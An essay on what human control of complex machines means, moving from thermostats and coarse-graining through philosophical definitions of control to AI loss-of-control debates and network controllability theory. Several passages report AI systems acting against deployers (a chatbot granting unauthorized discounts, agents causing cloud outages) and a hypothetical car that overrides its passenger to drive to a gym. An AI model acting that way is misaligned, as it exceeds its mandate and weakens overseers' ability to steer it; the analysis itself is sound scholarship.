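# What human control of a complex machine means, and at which level of description it holds

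## What are we asking when we ask whether people control a machine?

Controlling a machine means, roughly, being able to decide what it will do and then have it do that. People talk this way about drivers and cars, operators and power stations, and companies and the AI models they sell. Engineers have a mathematical theory of control, developed through work on steam engines, aircraft and chemical plants, and philosophers use the word in writing about action, causation and responsibility. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by it. This idea of control is harder to apply to machines with a great many parts, because whoever controls such a machine usually cannot decide what most of its parts do.

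Suppose someone sets a dial to 20 degrees Celsius, and the air in the room reaches that temperature and stays there. The air consists of an enormous number of moving molecules, and the person has not chosen the path of any of them. Most people would still say the room is under control. They are probably right, but it is harder to say why, since the temperature of the air is not separate from the motion of its molecules. The person seems to have fixed a fact about all the molecules together without fixing anything about any particular one.

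### The parts of a heated room

A controller is a person, group or device that chooses inputs to bring about an outcome, and an input is whatever the controller can set. The heated room has two controllers. The person sets the dial, and the thermostat opens and closes the furnace's gas valve according to that setting. The thermostat chooses only in a loose sense. It has no goals of its own and works towards a temperature that a human picked, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

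The output is the feature of the machine that the controller cares about or measures, in this case the air temperature. Disturbances are influences that the controller does not choose, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, or a door left open. The state is everything about the machine at a given moment that affects what it does next. For the room, that includes the air temperature, whether the furnace is burning, and how cold the walls are.

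Pearson's engineering textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* follows a house with a thermostat through a morning. It is 10 degrees outside and the thermostat is set to about 13. At six o'clock the setting rises to about 18. The thermostat opens the valve, the furnace adds heat faster than the house loses it, and the temperature climbs until it is slightly above the setting. The furnace then shuts off, the house cools until it is slightly below the setting, and the furnace lights again. So the temperature of a room "at 18 degrees" actually moves up and down within a narrow band around 18.

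This arrangement is an example of feedback. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, use the term for any two systems connected so that each influences the other. The furnace warms the air, and the temperature of the air, through the thermostat, turns the furnace on and off. A furnace on a timer has no feedback, because it burns for the same two hours whether the day is mild or freezing. Engineers call control by a timer open-loop and control by a thermostat closed-loop.

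Pearson's chapter gives figures for a car's cruise control that show how much feedback helps. In its simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour and each 1% of uphill slope subtracts 5. An open-loop controller with a target of 65 holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees, so the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% slope. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the gap between desired and actual speed. The same slope then slows the car by only about 0.05 miles per hour, a hundredth as much. The car settles at about 64.4 even on the flat, since with no gap there would be no throttle, but the designer can correct for that by setting the target slightly above 65. The closed-loop controller needs no information about the slope, because it responds to the loss of speed whatever the cause.

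Åström and Murray explain that a good thermostat shuts the heater off before the room reaches the setting, because heat takes time to spread and the heat already produced will finish warming the room.

The "or" in the definition of output above can cause trouble, because what a controller measures may not be what anyone cares about. A thermostat near a fire will keep the furnace off even when the study is cold. Pearson's chapter also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The worker was controlling the reading but not the temperature of the batch. Before asking whether someone is in control, it helps to specify what they are supposed to control.

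### One room, many descriptions

So far we have described the room by its temperature, walls and furnace. A physicist could instead describe the air in it by listing the position and motion of every molecule. These are two levels of description. A level of description is a choice of which differences between states to record and which to ignore.

Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, writes X for a system's fine state, meaning the position and momentum of every particle, and M(X) for the corresponding coarse state. The map M reduces the full list of positions and momenta to a much shorter description. Physicists call this reduction coarse-graining. Lebowitz gives the example of dividing a box into far fewer cells than there are particles and recording, for each cell, only the number of particles, their momentum and their energy, up to some tolerance. Many different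 fine states give the same coarse state.

The temperature of a simple gas in a closed box depends on the number of molecules and their total energy, not on how that energy is divided among them, so many different arrangements have the same temperature. If three molecules share three units of energy, and each holds a whole number of units, there are ten possible arrangements: one in which each molecule has one unit, three in which a single molecule has all three, and six in which the split is two, one and zero. The temperature is the same in all ten. With a hundred molecules and a hundred units, there are about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ arrangements.

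A cubic metre of air has about 2 × 10²⁵ molecules. In *Macroscopic and Microscopic Thermal Equilibrium*, Goldstein, Huse and colleagues (2016) estimate that the number of distinct energy levels such a volume has within a hundredth of a degree of 27 degrees Celsius is roughly a one followed by 10²⁵ zeros. This rough estimate treats the molecules as if they did not interact, so the exact exponent is unreliable, but any reasonable correction would still leave a number too long to write down.

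The mathematical physicist John Baez (2024) puts the same fact in terms of missing information. He describes entropy as the information about a system that we lack but could in principle learn. We can measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Hydrogen at standard temperature and pressure has an entropy of 130.68 joules per kelvin per mole. One joule per kelvin corresponds to 1.0449 × 10²³ bits and a mole is 6.0221 × 10²³ molecules, so the missing information comes to about 23 bits per molecule. By comparison, a person using a dial with 32 settings chooses among 32 outcomes, which is five bits for the entire room.

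Five bits can achieve something partly because averages over many molecules are very steady. The typical random fluctuation in such an average, relative to its size, is proportional to one over the square root of the number of molecules, as *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) works out for air pressure in a room. For 2 × 10²⁵ molecules, that is about two parts in ten trillion. Drafts, people walking about and warm air rising from a radiator disturb a real room far more than this. But steadiness does not amount to control, since with the furnace off the average would drift steadily towards the temperature outdoors.

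A room can be described at levels between a single temperature and a list of every molecule. Lebowitz's cells are one such level, and a grid of them would show the cold study that a single thermostat reading misses. Goldstein and colleagues accept that the choice of coarse variables is partly arbitrary. They think this is harmless for saying when a gas is in equilibrium, because any reasonable choice gives nearly the same answer. The choice matters more for judging whether a house is under control, since the answer can change with the grid.

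Christian List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level as a way of sorting a set of possibilities into groups and treating everything within a group as the same. The definition is a reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's suspicion that "level" is only a metaphor. One level is higher than another if its sorting is strictly coarser, meaning that it omits some of the lower level's distinctions and adds none. A thermometer that shows whole degrees is higher, in this sense, than one that shows tenths, because anyone with the finer reading can work out the coarser one. Some levels cannot be ranked this way. Neither a record of a room's temperature nor a record of its humidity is higher than the other, because each contains something the other leaves out.

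This makes the idea precise, but it also makes levels very easy to define. Sorting the states of the room by whether the left half holds an even or an odd number of molecules would give a level too, though a useless one. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) adds the condition that matters in practice, which is that the coarse description must remain predictive after most of the detail has gone. The odd-or-even description fails this condition. Temperature does much better, but it is not quite enough on its own. Someone who knows only that the air is at 19 degrees cannot say whether it is about to get warmer or colder without also knowing about the furnace and the walls. *What Is a Macrostate?* makes the general point that even when a fine description contains everything needed to forecast the next moment, a coarsened version of it usually does not. A usable coarse state for the room therefore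 includes several variables, one of which is air temperature.

Coarse-graining also applies to computers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats an algorithm as a coarse-graining of the hardware, which groups together all the physical systems that carry out the same steps. Two laptops with different chips can sort a list of names by the same method, just as two rooms can have the same temperature even though their molecules are arranged differently. Philosophers have called this multiple realizability since Jerry Fodor wrote about it in 1974, and *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) identifies it with the fact that maps from fine to coarse descriptions are many-to-one.

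### Three questions that run together

Suppose three visitors come to the heated room and each of them denies that it is under control.

One doubt is about what control is. Suppose a person sets the dial to 20 degrees on a mild day, when the room would have been at 20 with the heating off. Must a controller make a difference to what actually happens, or is it enough that the room would have gone to 22 if the person had turned the dial to 22? Chin and colleagues answer this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though it happens reliably. Rival definitions classify cases like the mild day differently.

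Another visitor points at the molecules. She may accept any definition of control you like and still say that nobody has it here, because nobody is steering the things that the room's air consists of. Her doubt concerns the level of description at which control holds. The natural reply is that the person controls the temperature and not the molecules. Whether that reply is stable, given that the temperature depends on nothing but the molecules, is a serious question and not a quibble about words. (Chin and colleagues also say that control comes at different levels, but they have levels of goals in mind. A delivery company wants parcels to arrive on time, and its driver wants to get a truck along a route. The distinction is useful, but one could draw it without ever changing how finely one describes the truck.)

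The last visitor has looked at the records and found that on Tuesday afternoon the room reached 23 degrees. He accepts the definition and the level but thinks there was not enough control. How much is enough depends on how far the output may stray and how often. Chin and colleagues illustrate the first with an office that somebody wants to keep within 2 degrees of 20, and the second with equipment that has to be within its operating conditions 95% of the time. They set no general threshold and leave it to whoever sets the goal. That seems fine for an office but less so for the nitroglycerin factory, where the people who would die in an explosion may not be the people who decided what counts as reliable.

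Resolving one of the three doubts does not resolve the other two. They are easy to confuse because people express all three with the same sentence, "it isn't really under control", and a reply to one can sound like a reply to another. For example, telling the visitor with the temperature records that no one could track every molecule does not help him, even though it is true.

### Why it matters now

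These questions matter little for a thermostat but much more for AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Its developers can read and change any of the numbers, but they did not choose them by hand. An automatic training process adjusted the numbers in small steps until the model's answers scored well, and the finished model's behavior still surprises its developers.

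That is nearly the reverse of the heated room, where the person at the dial decides the coarse outcome but cannot change the fine details. The developer can change every fine detail without being sure what the coarse outcome will be. If control meant access to the smallest parts, the developer would have complete control and the person at the dial would have none.

The surprises have practical consequences. The incidents that Chin and colleagues collect include cases where AI systems acted against the wishes of the organisations that deployed them. An Air Canada chatbot gave discounts against the airline's policy, and AI agents inadvertently caused outages while working on the code of Amazon's cloud computing service. These organisations may not have had access to the models' numbers, so the incidents are good evidence that AI systems surprise people, but weaker evidence that they do so even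 when people have full access to those numbers.

Chin and colleagues also complain that writers on "loss of control" to AI seldom say what control is, which leaves it unclear what there is to lose. They mention Lee, who argued in 2021 that there is nothing to lose because people never had control. That is true if control means choosing what each small part of a complicated machine does, though nobody controls the heated room in that sense either. If control means getting a complicated machine to do roughly what one wants, the claim is false, because people do that with a working thermostat.

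## What kind of relation is control?

Whether the person at the dial controls the room on a mild day, when it would have been at 20 degrees anyway, depends on the definition of control. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Joshua Shepherd, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Chin and colleagues (2026) have each proposed one. All four definitions fit a driver steering a car, but they differ on less ordinary cases, including the following four. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. A passenger gets into a taxi, says "the station" and looks at her phone until she arrives. A gambler bets once on 17 at roulette and wins. A man walks into his garden before dawn each day and orders the sun to rise, and it always does.

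### Four definitions

According to Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state A wants, out of B's "normal range of states". Control in this sense comes in degrees, because A may be able to drive B into some of these states but not others. The "wants" need not be human, according to Gentry's *Extended Control Systems* (2020). A only needs to have the goal that B move into a certain state, so a camera's autofocus can control the lens.

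Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Chin and colleagues summarise his 1948 view of control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. On this view, an outcome is controlled only if something measures it, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. This is narrower than engineers' usage, which also covers open-loop control, such as running a furnace on a timer.

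Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control* (2014), starts with people carrying out intentions. In his example, a hopeless baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits the first home run of his life. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended. Shepherd argues that he still did not control the ball, because he could not have done the same if the pitch had been an inch higher or one mile per hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures people's control by how often they succeed when they try to do the same thing in many different circumstances. If Bill throws at the bullseye in a hundred slightly different situations and hits it 11 times, his control regarding bullseyes is 0.11.

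Having control is different from exercising it on a particular occasion. On Shepherd's account, a person exercises control only if the result is close to what they intended, a result that close is normal for them, and it comes about in the way their successes normally do. The last condition excludes cases like one of Donald Davidson's, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the noise startles a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man got the death he intended, but not by exercising control.

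Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which leaves out B. They define a goal as a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would do. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a whole research community, and they call whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system".

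Not everyone is confident that control can be defined. tsvibt (2022), writing on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, admits to being able to indicate what control is only by listing related words. tsvibt's own attempts at a definition use words like "makes" and "determines", which already contain much of the idea, as does Dennett's "drive". Shepherd worried about a similar problem. Defining control as success that someone causes in the right way is circular if the right way is the controlled way. He replaces "the right way" with the way in which the person's successes normally come about. That seems to avoid the circularity, but it also means nobody can tell from a single success whether the person controlled it.

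### The sunrise and the lucky bet

A good definition of control should not imply that the man in the garden controls the sun. Dennett's definition excludes him through the word "whichever", because the sky is sometimes light and sometimes dark, and the man could not keep it dark until noon if he wanted to. If we counted only what the sky does at dawn, its normal range would have a single member, and only the word "drive" would exclude him. On Wiener's view, the man has no control because nothing he does feeds back into what the sun does. Chin and colleagues exclude him with their clause about foregone conclusions.

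Chin and colleagues treat control as an ability, so the person with the dial still has control on the mild day, though that clause seems to count against her as well. She could have set the dial to 22 and got 22, even though her goal happened to need no work that day. The same is true under Dennett's definition, for the same reason. So a controller need not make a difference every time, as long as they could have made one.

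The gambler got what she wanted and, unlike the man in the garden, helped to bring it about by putting her chip on 17. But she does not control the wheel in Dennett's sense, because she could not have put the ball in any of the other 36 pockets by wanting it there. She does not meet Chin and colleagues' criterion either, because she cannot reliably win, just as they say nobody can reliably win a lottery without cheating. She also has no feedback, since she cannot correct the ball once it is rolling. If she played all night and changed her bets according to the results, she would be measuring, comparing and acting, but she would not be regulating anything, because her bets would not affect where the ball lands.

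Shepherd's definition has more trouble with the gambler. A bet on 17 wins once in 37 spins, so her success rate, and by the definition her degree of control, is about 0.027. Someone betting on red, which covers 18 of the 37 pockets, would score 0.49, far more than Bill with his darts, which can't be right. Shepherd also holds that differences due to noise don't affect how much control someone exercises, and this helps with part of the problem. If a basketball player who makes half his free throws scores one and misses the next, and nothing relevant differed between them, he exercised no more control in scoring than in missing. The gambler likewise exercised no more control in winning than she would have in losing.

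But the bet on red still has a success rate of 0.49, higher than Bill's 0.11. The obvious fix is to compare a person's success rate with the rate they would get by not trying, or by choosing at random. Bill's 0.11 is then impressive, because a dart thrown blindly would rarely hit the bullseye, while the bet on red does no better than picking a colour by tossing a coin. The comparison also excludes the man in the garden, who would succeed just as often without trying. Counting successes alone would give him a perfect score, and Shepherd can exclude him only by requiring that the intention help to cause the result.

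### The thermostat and the passenger

The definitions disagree more deeply about the thermostat. Wiener considers it a clear case of control. As *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* explains his idea, a thermostat given a set point returns to it through negative feedback, which counteracts any deviation the thermostat detects. For Chin and colleagues, the person who chose the temperature is in control and the thermostat is not, because it sets no goals. Under Dennett's definition, the answer depends on whether a thermostat has wants, or something close enough.

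*Folk-Psychological Explanations* contains an argument that a thermostat has no goals. People explain a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it tries to keep the room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this physical account explains everything it does without mentioning 68 as a goal. According to the argument, we should therefore reject the account in terms of goals as false. This may well be right about goals in the full sense, but it matters less for control, because the person who chose the setting does have a goal. Gentry allows artifacts to have "derived" intentions, which come from people. A thermostat can then be a controller in the limited sense that it switches the furnace on and off for a purpose that a person chose.

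Gentry describes such arrangements as chains. A photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on, and the autofocus controls the lens. A person and a device form one extended control system if the device processes information about the thing it controls, and the person expects certain results from the device and has handed the task over to it. tsvibt's similar idea of goal delegation is that someone controls an outcome by making it the target of something else's control.

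The taxi passenger has delegated a goal to a driver instead of a device. She can send the taxi to the station, the airport or her aunt's house by naming the destination, which satisfies Dennett's definition as long as the states in question are places. She would also do well on Shepherd's measure, since taxis usually arrive despite traffic and closed roads. For Chin and colleagues, she has set a goal and used the taxi, including its driver, as her system. But the driver handles most of the feedback by watching the road and correcting the steering. If a controller had to have her own feedback loop, the passenger would be in control only to the extent that she would notice a wrong turn and object.

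Unlike a thermostat, which may break but can't refuse, the driver can also say no. tsvibt holds that making a request of a free person is not "cybernetic" control, partly because the person can refuse. Whether this defeats the passenger's control seems to depend on how likely the driver is to refuse, and for which destinations. If he will go anywhere except across the border, she still has control over most destinations. But her control depends on his continuing to agree, so she could lose it even if nothing about her changes.

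### What the definitions leave open

Nobody can apply these definitions without first filling in some blanks.

| Definition | Who can control | Which outcomes | Against which disturbances | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Anything with wants or goals | States in B's "normal range" | No mention | No threshold, but each state out of reach counts against control |
| Wiener | Machines and animals with feedback | Whatever goal the loop has | Those the loop can sense and counter | No threshold |
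| Shepherd | Agents with intentions, desires or similar states | What the agent intends or wants | Those in a "well-selected" set of circumstances | A success rate, with no pass mark |
| Chin and colleagues | Anything able to set goals | Attainable goals that are not foregone | Those that get in the way of the goal | Up to whoever sets the goal |

Control theorists replace Dennett's "can" with an exact mathematical test. Philosophers of responsibility often add that whatever produces the behaviour must respond to reasons.

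The level of description affects how much control a person has, because it determines which outcomes we count. Suppose someone heats a kitchen and a study with one furnace, using a dial that runs from 10 to 30 in whole degrees. If we describe the house by the kitchen's temperature in whole degrees, it has 21 states, and she can reach all of them. If we describe it by the temperatures of both rooms, it has 441 states, but on any given day she can reach at most 21 of them, because the dial has only 21 settings. Some of the others are within the house's normal range. For example, the study is warmer than the kitchen on sunny afternoons, but she cannot make it warmer on a dull day. On Dennett's definition, she has complete control of the house under the first description and very little under the second, although the dial and the furnace are the same.

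The word "goal" in Chin and colleagues' definition involves the same choice. A goal divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it is a level of description in Christian List's sense, with only two groups. For example, the goal of having the kitchen at 20 degrees puts all states with the kitchen at that temperature in one group, whatever the temperature of the study or the arrangement of the molecules.

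How much control Bill has over his darts depends on how finely one describes where they should go. Out of the same hundred throws, he hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times, so his control could be 0.11 or 0.82. A person controlling an AI system may not be free to choose the description, because in the interaction that *Controllable AI* (2026) describes, the controller sets an intervention and reads an output but never sees the internal state.

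Shepherd gives the fullest treatment of disturbances. He separates narrow control, measured while the surroundings stay fixed, from wide control, measured while they vary. A decent amateur may throw darts well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else, whereas a professional throws well in most places. Shepherd also separately measures "hot" control, in circumstances where something like fear or temptation works against the intention. He says the set of circumstances used to measure control must be large, must hold the person's powers fixed in some principled way, and must give an interesting measure of their control. Which measure is interesting depends on its purpose, and a landlord and a tenant may choose different ones for the same heating system. If the system holds 20 degrees on all 90 ordinary days of a winter and on 3 of the 10 coldest, its success rate is 93% over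 the whole winter, which the landlord would cite, and 30% over the coldest days, which the tenant would cite. Both figures are correct.

Who controls can be just as open a question, especially on Wiener's view. He pointed out that a game-playing program can learn to beat its own designer if it can identify the legal moves, score them as better or worse, and adjust its play to score higher. The program has the feedback loop. The designer chose the goal of winning and gets a program that wins, but doesn't choose the individual moves and loses every game against it. One could reasonably say that the designer controls the program's goal and the program controls the game.

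### Four ways to stop a car

Control is more complicated when a machine interprets instructions, because a person's words, intentions and interests may call for different actions. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and stops at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger could benefit from a workout.

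Yampolskiy holds that in the delegated case the AI is in control, and Dennett's definition supports him, because the car would still have gone to the gym if the passenger had wanted to go home. In the other three cases the passenger's request does change what happens, but how much it determines varies. Under explicit control the passenger decides when and where the car stops. Under implicit control the passenger decides that it stops soon, and the car decides where. Under aligned control the car acts on its guess about why the passenger wants to stop, which works if the guess is right. If the passenger had smelled smoke and the car had driven on for four miles to find a restroom, the passenger would not have controlled how soon it stopped, which was the reason for the request.

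A person can hand over decisions and still keep control. Suppose the passenger told the car last month to get them fitter by any means, and can cancel that instruction at any time. The trip to the gym is then much like the furnace coming on at six in the morning. Being able to change the goal later makes a great difference. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener liked to mention, an apprentice enchants a broom to do his work. The broom does it reliably, but he cannot make it stop, and when he chops it in half he ends up with two brooms. Chin and colleagues count being unable to re-set a goal as one way of losing control.

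Yampolskiy concludes from his four types that people cannot have both control and safety. A machine under their control may do unsafe things because people give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, and if the machine makes the decisions instead, people are no longer in control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that repeats the four types, agrees at least that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices for themselves.

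The dilemma is convincing about explicit and delegated control but much weaker about the types in between. A car that pulls onto the shoulder gives the passenger the stop they asked for and avoids the pile-up. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat implicit and aligned control as a trade-off, in which more freedom to interpret requests removes some dangers but gives up some control. They define loss of control as a failure of these two types, when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Steering is possible without detailed prediction, since the taxi passenger gets to the station without knowing which lanes the driver will use. Yampolskiy could reply that his subject is the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and that partial safety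 is impossible where human survival is at stake. That may be so, but a claim about how much control is enough does not show that the passenger in the car on the shoulder had no control.

Uuk and colleagues also repeat Yampolskiy's logical argument against complete explicit control, which is that no system can fully follow the order "Disobey me." This limits which sentences can work as commands, but it doesn't reduce the range of positions and speeds the passenger can make the car take, so the passenger loses no control on Dennett's definition.

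Uuk and colleagues use a definition of control that takes the point of view of the developer, who may be in a very different position from the passenger. Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user is allowed to control an AI, you are not controlling it. Similarly, a manufacturer might have no control over a car that perfectly obeys every passenger.

### Controlling a thing and getting what you want

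Chin and colleagues think that Yampolskiy's question, whether people control the AI, is the wrong one for many purposes. They argue that people want control so that they can do the things they care about, and that influence over other things is only a means to that. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. They add that a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without access to the physical interventions that engineering definitions assume.

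The choice affects what counts as losing control to AI. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, quoted by Chin and colleagues, Somani and colleagues describe loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI. But a court could receive so much fake evidence made with AI that it can no longer decide cases properly, even if the AI systems did exactly what their users asked and none gained any power over the court. Chin and colleagues count this as a loss of control because the court can no longer achieve its goals, though it isn't one under the RAND description.

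A serious objection to defining control by a person's own goals is that people could then gain control by wanting less. A prisoner who has given up on everything except pacing his cell sets attainable goals and achieves them every day. Chin and colleagues leave it to the goal-setter and the context to determine what is plausibly attainable, which does not answer the objection. Their best answer is that control also includes being able to set goals, and that losing this ability in one domain is a partial loss of control. On this view, the prisoner has lost control over where he goes even if he no longer minds.

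The two ideas are closer than this dispute suggests. *Impossibility Results in AI* defines control of A over B as A's ability to influence B to achieve A's "desired subset of state space", which includes both a thing and a goal. This definition is close to Dennett's if B is a particular machine, and close to that of Chin and colleagues if B is the whole world. Someone who asks whether people control a machine has already chosen the machine as B, so the farmer's dinner is a separate problem. The farmer's case still matters, because a person can have complete control of a machine and not get what they wanted it for.

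### Systems that run themselves

Some theorists deny that people control many of the things they claim to control. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, build on Niklas Luhmann's social theory and regard political systems and public debate as autopoietic, or self-producing. The standard example of such a system is a living cell, which makes its own parts. On their view, nobody can instruct or command a self-producing system from outside. People can only "perturb" it, and its response depends on its own workings. They call control a collapsing fantasy and recommend "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic.

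Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks very much like control. It involves observing how a system works and then shaping its conditions instead of issuing orders, and they count steering people through constraints and incentives as indirect control. They also think that without the word "control", people could not distinguish situations where someone can steer a system towards a goal from those where they cannot.

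In an example from tsvibt, a person sets a thermostat to 90 degrees Fahrenheit while an air conditioner runs in the window. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work harder. The person and the air conditioner both affect the heating from outside, but only the person determines the temperature. If "perturb" were the only word for both effects, we would lose this distinction.

Watson and Brezovec could answer that a furnace, unlike a parliament, is an input-output machine. Willke takes a position in between in *Forms of Societal Self-Steering*. He accepts that hierarchy cannot guide modern society as a whole and that society's parts steer themselves, but he still allows for what he calls contextual intervention.

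Chin and colleagues consider the disagreement partly one of framing, and they are probably right. But the theory of self-producing systems raises a doubt about reliability, which their definition requires. A government that taxes cigarettes to reduce smoking, for example, cannot make any particular smoker quit, and some smokers will buy smuggled cigarettes. If smoking still falls each time the tax goes up, the government has some control over how much the population smokes, but not over who smokes. If smoking falls after one increase and rises after the next, the government is only perturbing the amount of smoking, not controlling it.

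## What must a controller be able to do, sense and know?

The exact test that control theorists use in place of Dennett's "can" works for linear systems, which are machines whose behaviour fits the equation

x′ = Ax + Bu.

Here x is the machine's state, written as a list of n numbers, x′ is the rate at which those numbers change, and u is the input. A and B are tables of fixed numbers. A describes how the parts of the state affect themselves and one another when nobody intervenes, and B describes which parts the input affects directly and how strongly.

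A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) explains the test for this that Rudolf Kalman published in 1963. The test uses the columns of B, AB, A²B, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Their rank is the largest number of these columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n.

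The columns of B are the directions in which the input can push the state immediately, and the columns of AB are the directions in which the machine then carries that push. Someone balancing a stick on a palm has one input, the position of the hand, and two numbers to control, the position and velocity of the top of the stick. Moving the hand changes only the velocity directly, but the velocity then changes the position. The columns of B and AB are therefore independent, so one input is enough to control both numbers, at least while the stick is nearly upright and the linear equation is accurate.

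### One heater and two rooms

The house with a kitchen, a study and one furnace fails the test. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the kitchen and the study, in degrees above the temperature outdoors. If both rooms lose heat at the same rate and get the same amount from the furnace, then

x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = −x₂ + u.

One unit of time is how long an unheated room takes to lose about 63% of its extra warmth, say six hours. If u stays constant, both rooms settle at u degrees above the outdoor temperature.

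In this case B is the column (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), which is B with its sign reversed. The rank of [B, AB] is 1 instead of 2, so the house is not controllable. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates u and shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at the rate −(x₁ − x₂). The difference between the rooms therefore shrinks at a rate the furnace cannot affect.

The average of the two temperatures, m, follows the equation m′ = −m + u, so the furnace can bring it to any value. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the kitchen is at 10 and the study is at 4, and someone wants the average to be 20 in six hours. Running the furnace at u = 27.6 does this. Over those six hours the difference between the rooms falls from 6 degrees to 2.2, which leaves the kitchen at 21.1 and the study at 18.9. Any other way of running the furnace that brings the average to 20 at that moment produces the same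 two temperatures.

Engineers call the average output-controllable because the input can drive it to any value, regardless of the rest of the state. The test resembles Kalman's. If the output is y = Cx, the columns CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B must together have rank equal to the number of outputs. For the average, C is the row (½, ½) and CB is 1, so the rank is 1, as a single output requires. The kitchen, for which C is (1, 0), also passes. So the person at the dial can control the kitchen, the study or the average, but no two of them independently.

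Network scientists call control over a chosen set of parts "target control". Gao and colleagues proved in *Target control of complex networks* (2014) that in a tree-shaped network, one driven part can control several targets if each is a different number of steps from it. The two rooms do not meet this condition, since both are one step from the furnace.

Failing Kalman's test does little harm in this house because a difference of 6 degrees shrinks to about 0.1 after a day on its own. It would be much more serious if the difference grew.

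The test can also be too lenient or too strict. It allows inputs of any size, including negative ones, but a furnace cannot cool a room, so nobody can use it to bring the average temperature down faster than the house cools by itself. The test can be too strict when a linear equation is only an approximation. Liu and Barabási describe a car by its position, the direction it faces and the angle of its front wheels, with driving and steering as inputs. The linear approximation around a stationary car with straight wheels fails the test because it leaves out any way of moving sideways or turning. But drivers get into tight parking spaces by going back and forth with the wheels turned, and under the full equations a car can reach any position.

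### How many parts does someone have to drive?

Many machines have thousands of connected parts, and often nobody has measured how strong the connections are. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, showed how to use a network's wiring alone to calculate how many separate inputs are needed to control it. They treat each part as a node and draw a link from one node to another if the first affects the second. The answer holds for almost all possible link strengths.

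Their method relies on the fact that one node cannot steer two others independently, which is also why the furnace fails. They pick as many links as possible without any two starting at the same node or ending at the same node. If a picked link ends at a node, a controller can steer that node through the one where the link starts. Every other node needs its own input. If there are no other nodes, the network still needs one input. In a chain of four nodes, they can pick all three links, so one input at the start is enough. If a hub links to three other nodes, they can pick only one of those links, so the network needs three inputs.

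| Network | Nodes | Share needing their own input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger of two maps) | 4,441 | 96.5% | about 4,290 |
| Trust among users of the review site Epinions | 75,888 | 54.9% | about 41,700 |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | about 1,590 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% | 49 |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% | 9 |
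| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 1 |

Liu and colleagues were surprised that gene networks, which control cells, needed inputs at about 80% of their nodes, while several social networks needed very few. They suggested that a few individuals could in principle control a whole social network. That is true of the manufacturing company but not of Epinions, where more than half of the users would need inputs. They also found that the nodes needing inputs tend not to be hubs, and that the number of inputs depends mainly on how many links each node has, not on where those links go.

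Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, objected that biologists already control cells with far fewer inputs, turning one type of mammalian cell into another by boosting between one and five of about 30,000 genes. Liu and colleagues replied that this is not full control. Changing a cell's type moves it from one stable state to another, whereas their figure was the number of inputs needed to reach every possible combination of gene activity. Driving one gene is enough if it regulates many others and the differences among those others don't matter. These differences correspond to the difference between rooms in the two-room house.

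The 80% figure also partly reflects how incomplete biologists' maps of gene regulation are. The maps leave out most of the links, and Liu and colleagues estimated in the reply that the figure would fall to about 11% with ten times as many links.

A year later, Cowan and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. The figures above are based on the assumption that a node does nothing by itself, but most real parts do something. A room, for example, loses heat even if nothing else affects it. A network diagram shows this as a link from a node to itself. If every node has such a link, picking all of those links leaves no node over. A single input is then enough for a network of any size, so every number in the last column of the table becomes 1.

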